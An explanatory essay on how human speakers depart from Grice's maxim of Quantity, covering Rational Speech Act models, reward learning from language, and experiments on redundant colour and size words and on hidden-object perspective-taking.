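# How Human Speakers Depart from Gricean Informativeness, and What This Means for Learning Values from Language

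## Grice's maxims and the cooperative speaker assumed in reward learning

Gricean informativeness is the idea that cooperative speakers say as much as the occasion needs and no more. The philosopher Paul Grice presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967 and published it in 1975. Linguists use it to explain how listeners infer more from a sentence than its words literally mean. Computer scientists have since adopted it for some methods of teaching machines to infer what people value from what they say. These methods assume that people choose their words in roughly the way Grice described.

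Reward learning methods try to recover a person's reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for that person. Someone who asks for a cheap flight reveals a little of her reward function. How much she reveals depends on how she chooses her words, and in particular on whether she would have said so if she hated night flights. Grice's theory can be used to predict this, and so to interpret her request. If real speakers don't behave as the theory predicts, a machine that relies on it will misinterpret her.

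### The maxims

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes talk as normally a joint effort in which each party recognises a shared purpose, or at least a direction that both accept. Under Grice's cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He divides the maxims under this principle into four groups, three of which are Quality, Relation and Manner. Under Quality, speakers should try to say what is true, and not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant. Manner concerns wording, and under it speakers should avoid obscurity and ambiguity and be brief and orderly.

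The remaining group, Quantity, has two maxims. Quantity-1 is "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and Quantity-2 is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". Grice compared following them to helping someone mend a car. If the mechanic needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six. The right amount of information depends on the current purpose of the exchange. For example, "In France" is a full answer for someone counting countries, but it doesn't tell a postman where to deliver a letter.

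Grice had doubts about Quantity-2, the maxim against giving more information than is required. He conceded that a speaker who says too much may only be wasting time, but surplus detail can also raise side issues, and hearers may look for a point in it that the speaker never intended. His own doubt was that the maxim of Relation may make Quantity-2 unnecessary, since a speaker who keeps to what is relevant will leave out the surplus anyway.

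The maxims help explain what hearers infer when a speaker seems to break one. In one of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday in France and would like to see a friend, C. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France". B knows that this is too little for A's purpose. A can make sense of the reply by supposing that B doesn't know the town, since a fuller answer would then have broken the maxim of Quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* notes that the maxims often conflict in this way. In another example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and praises only his English and his attendance. The teacher knows the pupil's work and what the reader wants to hear about, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice calls this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature.

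Both hearers reason from what the speaker left out, but one concludes that B doesn't know the answer and the other that the teacher has a low opinion of the student. A hearer can tell which explanation is right only by knowing what the speaker knows.

Grice presented his maxims as expectations and presumptions, and *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes them as a guide to what listeners expect of a cooperative speaker. A rambling or cryptic speaker is therefore not a counterexample to Grice's theory, which already allows for speakers who fail a maxim. He listed four ways this can happen: a speaker may quietly violate a maxim, and perhaps mislead; openly opt out of it; find that it clashes with another maxim; or flout it so blatantly that the hearer has to look for a reason.

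That defence has limits. Grice's first explanation of why hearers presume that speakers follow the maxims was that people do in fact follow them, and have done so since childhood. He found this answer dull, though adequate at a certain level, and hoped to show that the practice was also rational, but he was unsure whether he could. If speakers often departed from the maxims without any sign that a hearer could notice, hearers would still presume that they were following them, and would draw false conclusions. A linguist could still explain what hearers infer, but an engineer who wants a machine to infer what people want would have a problem, because the machine's conclusions are only as good as its assumption about the speaker. Evidence about how speakers behave therefore matters much more to reward learning than it does to Grice.

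Grice also admitted that he had stated the maxims as though the purpose of talk were the most effective exchange of information. He called this too narrow and said the scheme needed to cover influencing and directing what other people do. He also mentioned further maxims that speakers observe, such as "Be polite". Telling a machine what one wants falls largely within the uses of language that he left for later.

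### What speaker and listener share

How much information a listener needs depends on what he already has. In Grice's account, a hearer works out an implicature from the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. He also relies on the fact, or supposed fact, that all of this is available to both parties and that both know or assume it is. What speaker and listener both know, and take each other to know, is usually called common ground. Two people cooking together both see the pan on the stove, and each sees the other looking at it. Privileged ground is what only one of them sees or knows. If one cook opens the fridge and finds two cartons of milk behind the door, the second carton is in her privileged ground until she mentions it.

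Overspecification means giving more detail than the listener needs to identify what the speaker means. "Pass me the blue mug" is overspecified if there is only one mug on the table. Underspecification means giving too little detail for the listener to identify what the speaker means, as with "Pass me the mug" when there are three. A speaker who can see only one of the three mugs may not realize that this request is ambiguous to a listener who can see them all. An observer's judgment of whether the speaker said enough can therefore depend on whose view the observer takes.

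### The Rational Speech Act model

A machine needs a numerical version of Grice's hearer, which the Rational Speech Act (RSA) family of models provides. In these models, a speaker chooses words by their effect on a literal listener, and a pragmatic listener reasons backwards from that choice. The speaker model is a rule that gives the probability of each utterance for each thing the speaker might mean or want. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) presents the basic version, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, as three rules. In these rules, s is a state of the world, u is an utterance, and P(s) is how likely the listener thought s was before hearing the utterance.

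Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the right-hand side is computed for every option and the results are scaled to add up to one. T(u, s) is 1 if the utterance is true of the state and 0 if it is false, so the literal listener rules out every state in which the utterance is false. C(u) is the cost of an utterance, such as the effort of saying it. α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best utterance. When α is 1 and C(u) is 0 for every utterance, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the right state after hearing it.

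In the standard example, as *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* presents it, a speaker has drawn an object from an urn and wants to tell a hearer which one. It is common knowledge that the urn held a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. She may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All three objects were equally likely to be drawn, no word carries a penalty, and α is 1.

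A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle 1/2 each. "Square" also leaves him split in half, between the two squares, while "circle" and "green" each settle the matter. Now take the speaker. If she drew the blue square, her two true words, "blue" and "square", are equally good, and she says each half of the time. If she drew the blue circle, "circle" is twice as good as "blue", so she says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3. The full set of choices looks like this:

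| Object drawn | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

When the pragmatic listener hears "blue", he compares the probability that the speaker would say it for the blue square, 1/2, with the probability that she would say it for the blue circle, 1/3. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives the square a probability of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. The literal listener gave each 0.5. The two listeners differ only because the pragmatic one takes into account that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

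The setting α measures, in effect, how much the listener trusts the speaker to follow Grice's maxims. As *Colors in Context* (2017) explains, the more reliably the speaker picks the best word, the more a listener will infer from her not picking it. Raising α from 1 to 4 in the urn example cuts the speaker's chance of saying "blue" for the blue circle from 1/3 to 1/17, and raises the listener's confidence in the blue square from 0.6 to about 0.89. As α falls towards zero, his confidence falls towards 1/2. If a modeller sets α too high, the listener becomes very sure of things the speaker never meant to convey.

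The other setting is the prior. Scontras and colleagues point out that a strong enough prior can outweigh the pragmatic inference. Suppose the listener initially thought the blue circle twice as likely as the blue square. If he took "blue" literally, he would give the circle a probability of 0.67. Reasoning about the speaker lowers this to 0.57, so he still considers the circle more likely.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker rule amounts to a product of three factors, which they match to Grice's maxims: whether the utterance is true (Quality), how few states it leaves open (Quantity), and how economical it is (Manner). Quantity-2 has no factor of its own. Suppose the speaker can also say "blue circle" at no extra cost. It picks out the blue circle exactly as well as "circle" does, so she uses each 0.4 of the time and "blue" the remaining 0.2. She prefers the shorter form only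 if the extra word has a positive cost. The basic model's speaker thus avoids surplus detail because words take effort, whereas Grice also worried that it might mislead. (The result changes in Degen and colleagues' model, where words can fit objects to varying degrees.) *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* describes the cost term as one side of a trade-off, since unambiguous utterances tend to be unwieldy.

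### Why reward learning wants a speaker assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people value from what they do, without using their words. A basic difficulty is that the same action can be explained by reward functions that are exact opposites in that situation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. The odds are against that, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and believe, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that he has the tens.

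In the general result, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since we can choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. More observation cannot help, because the result holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

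A preference for simple explanations of a person's behavior does not rule out the absurd ones, because they are very simple. She might want nothing and just act as she does, she might want exactly to perform each action she performs, or she might want the reverse of all this and be perfectly bad at getting it. Worse, reversing the sign of both planner and reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

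People do infer each other's wants from behaviour, and they often agree about them. Armstrong replies in *Is my result wrong* that they can do this because humans share certain assumptions, which a machine would also need. He and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning claims about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from any amount of observation.

An obvious way to define human values is to trust what people say. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong objects that people sometimes lie, mislead or tell less than the full truth. Having people label the lies doesn't solve the problem, because the labels are also things people say. He concludes that a definition based on such statements would be somewhat useful but would probably fail badly in odd cases.

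Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. A woman who says that she hates mushrooms may hate them, or she may be a contrary person who says the opposite of what she feels. A model of a cooperative speaker avoids this ambiguity by fixing the planner for one kind of action, speech. To learn from an utterance u, a machine needs a value for P(u | R), the probability that a person with reward function R would say u, and the speaker model supplies it. The third RSA rule then applies, with reward functions in place of coloured shapes. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, build a learner this way. They note that observed behaviour often fits several reward functions, and that one remedy is the stronger assumption that the human is actively teaching. The learner narrows down the possibilities by relying on this assumption, so if it is false,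 the learner will settle on the wrong ones.

### What the speaker mentions and what she leaves unsaid

A literal learner uses only the literal meaning of an utterance. A pragmatic learner also draws conclusions from the speaker's choice of those words over others. Suppose a woman looking for a flat is equally likely to care about price alone or about both price and quiet. She can ask for "somewhere cheap" or "somewhere cheap and quiet", and speaking again takes no effort. She asks for "somewhere cheap".

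The literal learner concludes that she cares about price and leaves the probability that she cares about quiet at one half. The pragmatic learner uses the speaker model. If she cared about price alone, "somewhere cheap" would be the only true thing to say, so she would say it every time. If she also cared about quiet, she would say it 1/3 of the time, because the longer request identifies her wishes twice as well. The odds are therefore three to one that she cares about price alone, so the pragmatic learner is 75 per cent sure that noise does not bother her, even though she never mentioned it.

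The speaker assumption lets a learner draw one inference from what a person mentions and another from what she leaves unsaid, and the two depend on different maxims. If she says that price matters, the learner can conclude that it does, provided that she is truthful. A pragmatic learner may also infer that price matters enough to be worth mentioning, but this depends on Quantity-2, the maxim that Grice doubted. A speaker who overspecifies will make a passing detail look like a preference, though the learner can still fall back on the literal content of what she said.

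The inference from silence has no such guaranteed minimum. It relies on Quantity-1 to assume that she would have asked for quiet if it mattered to her. It also assumes that she had thought of noise and didn't think her wish for quiet was too obvious to mention. If she underspecifies, a strong preference looks like indifference, and the learner may rent her a noisy room.

What a listener can infer from silence also depends on the speaker's purpose. Grice's maxims refer to the current purposes of an exchange, and Sumers and colleagues depart from his emphasis on information by modeling a speaker who picks the utterance that will earn the listener the most reward. Their example is a guide who teaches someone to forage for mushrooms. In simulations, a guide who expects the learner to choose only from the patch in front of them talks about the spotted red mushroom there. A guide who expects the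 learner to forage alone for a long time talks about green mushrooms, which will be more useful to know about later, although greenness has no bearing on the present patch. The first guide may therefore think green very valuable and still not mention it. A learner who mistook her for the second would infer from her silence that green hardly matters. Sumers and colleagues warn that such inferences go wrong whenever the model of the speaker is wrong.

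The theorem about planners and rewards implies that researchers cannot test the speaker model from a speaker's words alone, but they can test it if they already know what she means. An experimenter shows a speaker several objects, marks one, and asks her to describe it so that a listener can pick it out. Because the experimenter knows which object she means, the experimenter can count how often she says too little or too much.

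## Picture-description experiments on redundant detail

Degen and colleagues ran a picture-description experiment as an online game with 58 pairs of people in the United States, plus seven pairs who dropped out early. Each critical display held three to five objects of one kind, such as pins, in two sizes and two colours. A thick border marked the target only on the speaker's screen. The objects appeared in a different order on each screen, so the speaker could not identify the target by its position. The speaker typed a message, the listener clicked on an object, and both then learned whether the choice was correct.

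Suppose the target is a small blue pin and the other objects are a big blue pin and a big red pin. "The small pin" is enough to identify the target, because no other pin is small. "The small blue pin" is overspecified, and "the blue pin" is underspecified.

### How often speakers say more than they need

In *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (2006), Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira found that speakers gave more detail than necessary almost a third of the time. Rates in other experiments range from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on the display, the language, the kind of object and the instructions.

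Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, tested several of these influences on 39 English-speaking and 39 Spanish-speaking students. Each student looked at a picture of a paper doll and, for each garment it was wearing, asked the experimenter to click on that garment in a display of four. The four garments were always of different kinds, so "the dress" was enough and any mention of colour was redundant. Some students saw displays with four different colours, while others saw displays with only one. Rubio-Fernández compared the results with those of parallel experiments that used geometrical shapes. The table gives the share of requests that included a redundant colour word.

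| Speakers | Clothes, four colours | Clothes, one colour | Shapes, several colours | Shapes, one colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 37% | 46% | 0% |
| Spanish | 59% | 5% | 14% | not reported |

Speakers mentioned colour much more often when the objects differed in colour, which is when a colour word can help someone find the right one. They mentioned it more for clothes than for shapes, and Rubio-Fernández suggests this is because colour matters more to us in clothes.

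She attributes the gap between the languages to word order. An English listener hears "blue" before "dress" and can start looking for blue things at once, but a Spanish listener hears "el vestido azul" and, in a display of four objects, may have found the dress before the colour word arrives. *Contrast perception as a visual heuristic in the formulation of referential expressions* (Long, Moore and colleagues, 2021) describes later work in which the gap disappeared in more crowded displays, where a late colour word can still save the listener some searching. Kursat and Degen, in *Perceptual Difficulty Differences Predict Asymmetry in Redundant Modification*, consider the evidence across languages far from clear.

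Individual speakers differed widely from the averages. Six English speakers mentioned colour consistently and account for most of the 37 per cent in the table, while most of the others in that group hardly ever mentioned it. A learner that expected every speaker to add colour about a third of the time would be wrong about nearly all of them.

A paragraph of instructions can also change how often speakers mention redundant colours. In a second experiment, Rubio-Fernández had 29 Spanish speakers ask for objects in grids of twelve, which included some objects in their usual colour and some in an unusual one, such as a pink banana. Fourteen speakers received ordinary instructions. They mentioned unusual colours 14 per cent of the time, and all the mentions came from two people. The other fifteen also read that earlier participants had caused confusion by overlooking a second object of the same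 kind, such as a small box next to a big one. This was untrue, and no grid contained two objects of the same kind, but these speakers mentioned unusual colours 67 per cent of the time. Neither group ever mentioned a usual colour.

The speakers who read the warning seem to have added colour where leaving it out might mislead the listener. Rubio-Fernández cites an experiment by Huettig and Altmann (2011) in which people who heard "spinach" looked at green things. A listener who hears "the banana" will presumably look for something yellow, so telling him that it is pink keeps him from looking for the wrong colour.

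Speakers also carry habits over from one display to the next. When Belke and Meyer (2002) mixed single-coloured and multicoloured displays of shapes, speakers mentioned colour in up to 66.5 per cent of the single-coloured ones. Rubio-Fernández's English speakers, who saw only single-coloured displays of shapes, never mentioned colour. Long and colleagues found the same kind of carry-over when they reanalysed descriptions by 60 young adults, half of whom had seen a mix of both kinds of display. Of those 30, 11 mentioned colour in at least one single-coloured display, and all 11 had already used a colour word for a multicoloured one. The effect did not appear across all 200 adults in the original experiment, which Long and colleagues attributed to older people's tendency to mention colour anyway.

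Dunn and Cai (2025), summarised in *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), ran three experiments in which people typed descriptions for a partner they believed to be either a human or a computer. The partner either always or never included a redundant word in its own descriptions. In all three experiments, people used more redundant words when the partner did, to about the same extent whether they thought it was a human or a computer. In one experiment, they also used more redundant words with the computer overall. A machine that asks questions in a wordy style may therefore get wordier answers, whatever the person wants.

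Finally, researchers count redundancy differently. Koolen and colleagues (2013) asked people to describe pictures of furniture. Degen and colleagues report that these speakers mentioned colour unnecessarily in roughly 4 to 10 per cent of descriptions when the scene varied little, and in 18 to 28 per cent when it varied more. These figures include every mention of colour. In one experiment the listener needed to know the size, so "the brown chair" counted as redundant even though it didn't give the size. Rubio-Fernández, by contrast, counted only descriptions that combined a colour word with a noun.

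Therefore, no single rate of overspecification will suit a speaker model. Researchers building one need to know what makes speakers add detail. The best clue is that speakers add some kinds of detail much more readily than others.

### Colour words, size words and material words

Speakers add redundant colour words far more often than redundant size words. In experiments by van Gompel and colleagues (2019), which Degen and colleagues use as a benchmark, speakers added a redundant colour word to 79 per cent of descriptions when size was enough to identify the target, but a redundant size word to only 7 per cent when colour was enough. Degen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their own game. They also found that speakers were more likely to call a small pin among big ones "blue" when more of the big pins were red. Redundant size words increased in a similar way, but much less.

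Speakers also add redundant colour words more often than redundant material words. Kursat and Degen found this when pairs of people played a similar game with four objects of the same kind, such as four chairs, where either colour or material was enough to identify the target. Some speakers avoided naming the material even when it was all the listener needed. Instead of "the metal table", they wrote something like "the shiny blue table", which is longer and describes the metal indirectly.

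The asymmetry between colour and size varies with the display, however. Long and colleagues cite displays in which the target was the largest or smallest object in view, and speakers added redundant size words 60 per cent of the time. Speakers can also overspecify with nouns. Degen and colleagues point out that people say "the dog" when it is the only animal present and "the animal" would be enough.

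### Does redundant detail break Quantity-2?

Many psychologists have taken these results as evidence against Grice. If speakers should say no more than the exchange requires, and the listener needs only "the small pin", then a speaker who adds "blue" violates Quantity-2. She also makes an unnecessary effort, which is a problem for any theory in which people choose their words rationally. Degen and colleagues note that researchers have found much support for Quantity-1, since speakers usually avoid saying too little, but that speakers systematically violate Quantity-2. Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira concluded that people are "only moderately Gricean".

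Rubio-Fernández replies that a description should be judged by how efficiently it helps the listener find the object, since that is the speaker's purpose in asking for it. When there is only one cup on a table, "the blue cup" may work better than "the cup" if everything else is white, but the word "blue" is useless if everything else is blue too. The description fits exactly one cup in both cases, so counting how many cups it fits does not distinguish them.

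This reply is compatible with Grice's wording, since he tied the required amount of information to the purpose of the exchange, and a word that speeds up the search is arguably part of what that purpose requires. But if every helpful word counts as required, only useless words can violate Quantity-2, and the reply could fit too many results unless we know in advance which words are useless. English speakers named the colour in more than a third of their requests for clothes when all the clothes were the same colour, so the word could not narrow the search. Rubio-Fernández attributes this to the importance of colour in clothing, which may well be right, but that is a different explanation from efficiency.

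*Overinformative Speakers Are Cooperative* (Rubio-Fernández, 2019) tested the efficiency account more directly by changing what the listener knew. Speakers used redundant colour words more often when colour could help the listener search the display. When the listener already knew which shape was the target, speakers didn't use them at all. The colours were just as visible to the speaker in that case, but the listener no longer needed help finding the target. This is the best evidence that speakers' use of redundant colour words depends partly on the listener.

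Results are mixed on whether the extra words help the listener. Long and colleagues list seven publications from 1982 to 2021 in which redundant words made objects easier to find. In her 2016 paper, Rubio-Fernández also reported an eye-tracking experiment comparing short and redundant instructions for the same displays. Listeners found the target faster with the redundant instructions in every type of display.

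Engelhardt and colleagues (2011), however, argued that overspecified descriptions impair comprehension. Their listeners heard descriptions such as "the red square" while looking at only two shapes. Rubio-Fernández objects that a colour word can hardly speed up the search when there are only two shapes, so we would expect to see only the extra effort of processing the word.

The other two experiments in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* tested listeners. Listeners judged overspecified descriptions no worse than concise ones, but their eye movements as they heard such descriptions suggested momentary confusion. The reason may be partly grammatical, since the paper attributes the result to how listeners first interpret a sentence's structure as they hear it. Someone who hears "Put the apple on the towel in the box" may at first think the apple should go on the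 towel, when the phrase "on the towel" only describes where the apple is now. An extra adjective such as "blue" does not create this ambiguity.

These findings are compatible if a redundant word always takes some time to process but sometimes saves more time than it takes. The word should save more time when there are many objects and it rules out most of them, and almost none when there are only two objects or all the objects share the property. So it is too general to say either that redundant detail helps listeners or that it confuses them.

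### A speaker model with graded word meanings

The basic RSA model cannot explain why a speaker would prefer "the small blue pin" to a shorter description that identifies the target equally well. It predicts this preference only if the extra word has a negative cost, which makes little sense.

Degen and colleagues change one assumption of the basic model by letting a word fit an object to any degree between 0 and 1, instead of being only true or false. Suppose "small" fits a small pin to degree 0.8 and a big pin to degree 0.2, while "blue" fits a blue pin to degree 0.99 and a red pin to degree 0.01. We can think of these numbers as reliabilities. Size words are less reliable because people may disagree about what counts as small, whereas they usually agree about what is blue. We multiply the degrees for "small" and "blue" to find how well "small blue" fits an object.

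The literal listener then divides his belief among the objects in proportion to how well the words fit each of them. Take the display with a small blue target, a big blue pin and a big red pin, in which size is enough. His chance of choosing the target is:

After "small": 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67

After "small blue": (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.80

Because "small" is unreliable, it leaves the big red pin with a probability of about 0.17. Adding "blue" reduces this to almost zero. The colour word is redundant if every listener interprets "small" perfectly, but it helps prevent a mistake if some of them might not.

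Now suppose that the other two pins are a big red one and a small red one, so that colour is enough:

After "blue": 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.98

After "small blue": (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.99

Here the listener was already almost certain, so the size word adds less than a percentage point. The same calculation shows why the other objects in the display matter so much. The target in each row of the following table is a small blue pin.

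| Other pins in the display | Short description | Listener's success | With the redundant word | Listener's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One big blue, one big red | "small" | 0.67 | "small blue" | 0.80 |
| Two big blue | "small" | 0.67 | "small blue" | 0.67 |
| One big blue, three big red | "small" | 0.50 | "small blue" | 0.80 |
| One big red, one small red | "blue" | 0.98 | "small blue" | 0.99 |

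The colour word doesn't help identify the target if all the pins are blue, because it fits each of them equally well, but it helps a great deal if most of the others are red. This matches the finding that people add more redundant colour words when more of the other objects differ from the target in colour.

How often the speaker chooses the longer description depends on α, the parameter in the RSA speaker rule that sets how consistently she picks the best description. With α at 1 and no cost for words, she would choose "small blue" over "small" 54 per cent of the time in the first display and over "blue" 50 per cent of the time in the last, which is almost no asymmetry. With α at 20 and a cost of 0.125 for an extra word, the figures become 75 and 9 per cent, close to the 79 and 7 per cent that van Gompel and colleagues observed. Colour words and size words have the same cost in this calculation,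 so the asymmetry comes entirely from their different reliabilities.

Degen and colleagues tested the model on 2,076 descriptions from their game. They estimated five parameters from the data: the reliability of colour words and of size words, a penalty for using each, and a parameter with the same role as α. The estimated reliabilities were 0.88 for colour and 0.79 for size, and the estimated penalties were close to zero. With these estimates, the model's predictions correlated with the observed proportions of each type of description at 0.99 across conditions, and at 0.85 when they also separated the results by object.

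Degen and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.99 on the same descriptions they had used to estimate the five numbers. It shows that the model can reproduce the pattern, which the basic RSA model cannot, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict descriptions of new objects or by new speakers.

Some figures in the 2019 version of the paper also don't match its equation. For reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.99, its table shows the listener's success rising from 0.48 to 0.50 when the speaker adds colour, and falling from 0.57 to 0.52 when she adds size. These figures don't follow from the equation as printed, but they do if one first takes the exponential of each degree of fit. The estimates seem to belong to this exponential version as well. If we put them into the printed equation, the speaker adds a redundant size word more than 90 per cent of the time in the three-pin display where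 colour is enough, which real speakers don't do. Colour is the more useful word to add on either calculation, so the explanation of the asymmetry still holds. But the claim that the model needs no penalty for extra words holds only for the exponential version.

Other models can produce the asymmetry too. Some earlier computer programs for generating descriptions gave the shortest one that worked, while others considered colour before size and kept every word that ruled something out. Degen and colleagues explain that the first type never overspecifies and the second adds redundant colour far more regularly than people do. Van Gompel and colleagues' model picks a sufficient property, then adds others with a probability that depends on how salient each one is and how eager the speaker is to add detail. It produces the basic asymmetry, but Degen and colleagues object that it doesn't readily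 explain why the rate of redundant description changes with the other objects in the display or with how unusual the target's colour is.

The graded model does not explain why size words should be less reliable than colour words. Degen and colleagues point out that a pin is small only in comparison with other pins, whereas people can judge its colour by looking at it alone. People also rate colour words as less subjective than size words. Another possible source of unreliability is how hard it is to see whether an object has the property. Kursat and Degen tested this by asking people to judge as quickly as possible whether pictured objects had a given colour or were made of a given material. People were slower and less accurate for material, which speakers mention less often than colour when it's redundant.

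This result only partly supports the idea. If difficulty drives redundancy, speakers should also mention easily recognised materials more often than obscure ones, but Kursat and Degen found no sign of this. The test was weak because they had deliberately chosen the easiest colours and the hardest materials, so difficulty varied little within each group. Still, without an effect of difficulty within each group, the evidence is only a comparison between colour and material, which differ in many other ways.

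### Do speakers mention colour because it is easy?

The main rival to the efficiency account is that speakers mention colour for their own convenience. Colour is easy to notice, and saying "blue" may be easier than checking whether the listener needs it. Pechmann (1989) observed that speakers often began an overspecified description before they had finished scanning the display, which suggests that they name an obvious property first and work out what distinguishes the target afterwards.

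Rubio-Fernández gives two answers to this explanation. The first is that it can only explain redundancy in large displays, since a speaker can see at a glance that four garments are all different. The second is that a truly egocentric speaker, who plans an utterance from her own knowledge without allowing for the listener's, would leave out the colour, say "the cup" and let the listener ask which one. But this second answer overlooks the possibility that a speaker might say "blue" just because she notices the colour, without any thought for the listener.

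Some speakers check more than their eye movements suggest. Long and colleagues cite experiments by Davies and Kreysa (2017), in which some speakers never looked directly at a second object of the same kind as the target. These speakers still added a distinguishing word 62 per cent of the time when there was such an object, and only 3 per cent of the time when there wasn't. They must have noticed it in their peripheral vision. A speaker who starts talking early therefore may not have ignored the alternatives.

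Long and colleagues ran three experiments to find out what triggers the extra words. In one, 31 students described shapes in displays of nine. Every shape was different, so "the star" was always enough. Speakers mentioned colour when the shapes differed in colour, but often mentioned size or border instead when the shapes were all one colour and differed in size and border style. So speakers seem to add whatever property varies in the display, rather than defaulting to colour whenever a scene is complicated.

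Long and colleagues present this as evidence against Degen and colleagues' account, on which more variation in a scene leads to more redundant colour words. But the objection applies better to Koolen's furniture pictures, where the scenes with little variation were also the ones with no difference in colour. In the graded model, a colour word adds nothing if all the objects are the same colour, as the table of pins shows, but a size word can still help. The model therefore predicts the broad pattern that Long and colleagues found.

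Another of their experiments used oddly coloured objects, such as a yellow pig. The 32 speakers often mentioned the unusual colours when the display contained many colours, but not when everything in it was yellow. This suggests that surprise alone does not explain why speakers mention such colours, since a yellow pig is equally odd in both displays.

In the last experiment, which tested ease directly, 54 people named the colour of a shape as fast as they could, with no listener to inform. They took 164 milliseconds longer in multicoloured displays than in single-coloured ones, perhaps because the other colour names competed with the right one. So speakers add colour more often in the displays where it is harder to name, which is evidence against ease as an explanation for the difference between displays. Ease may still contribute to the asymmetry between colour and size, because the experiment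 doesn't show whether colour is easier to name than size in the same display.

Kursat and Degen made a rough check of that kind for material. If speakers preferred colour because its words come to mind more readily, phrases such as "blue chair" should be more common than phrases such as "metal chair". In Google's collection of printed books, however, the material phrases from their experiment were more frequent. Frequency in books is only one influence on how easily a word comes to mind, and Kursat and Degen say their results can't show whether redundant words help the speaker or the listener.

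The simplest version of the convenience account, on which speakers mention whatever catches their eye, fits this evidence poorly, especially the finding that redundant colour words disappear when the listener already knows the target. But the evidence doesn't show that speakers work out what each listener needs before they speak. Long and colleagues propose an intermediate account, in which speakers learn from experience that contrasting properties help listeners, and come to mention them by habit when they see a contrast. This is a low-effort form of audience design, the shaping of an utterance to what a particular listener knows and needs. It would explain why speakers are usually helpful and why they sometimes keep naming colours when everything in the display is blue.

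### From coloured pins to wants and values

The experimenter chooses the target in all of these games, so a speaker who types "the small blue pin" is not expressing a preference for blue. A customer in a shop who says the same words might want a blue pin in particular, or might be helping the clerk see which pin she means. The experiments show that people often use descriptive words to help a listener identify an object, so a machine should not treat every such word as expressing a preference.

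These rates do not apply when people describe what they want. An experimenter can call a word redundant because she knows the target and can count the alternatives that each word rules out. A man who asks an agent for a quiet flat with a north-facing study has no marked target, and the agent may not know which flats will come on the market. He might have mentioned "north-facing" in passing, or he might be a painter who cares about little else. We would need to know what he wants before we could decide whether the word was redundant.

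The idea of graded meanings may carry over better, because many of the words people use for their wishes, such as "cheap", "quiet" and "soon", resemble "small" in that their meaning depends on a comparison. If speakers add "blue" because "small" is unreliable, they may also say "somewhere cheap, under £900 a month" because "cheap" is unreliable. The figure would then clarify the adjective, and a listener would be wrong to infer from the repetition that price matters twice as much to the speaker. None of these experiments tested this extrapolation.

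It would be riskier to generalise from how seldom speakers in these games say too little, because the task makes it easy to say enough. The target has a border around it, the alternatives are few and visible, and in the online games the speaker finds out after each description whether it worked. Both players also see the same objects, so whatever stands out to the speaker probably stands out to the listener. Someone explaining what she wants from a flat, by contrast, has to think of everything that matters to her, and her listener can't see her wants or many of the circumstances behind them. She may not discover what she left out until she has moved in.

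## Hidden-object experiments on privileged knowledge

In the picture-description games, speaker and listener saw the same objects, so a speaker could judge what her listener needed by looking at her own screen. In other experiments, psychologists prevent this by hiding an object from the listener. Suppose a speaker has to describe a small triangle. She can also see a large triangle, but she knows that a barrier hides it from the listener. The listener sees only one triangle, so "the triangle" is enough. If she says "the small triangle", she is comparing it with something in her privileged ground, which is what only she can see. Researchers call this leaking privileged information, because a listener who notices the needless "small" can guess that the barrier hides a larger triangle.

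Size words suit this test better than colour words because, as Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) explain, people seldom mention an object's size unless there is another of the same kind in a different size. Even so, some speakers say "small" out of habit. To measure how much the hidden object affects what speakers say, experimenters need a baseline for how often they mention size when the barrier hides something unrelated. *Grammatical Perspective-Taking in Comprehension and Production* (2023) treats the rate of unnecessary modifiers as a measure of the speaker's bias towards her own view, but only the part above the baseline can be due to the hidden object.

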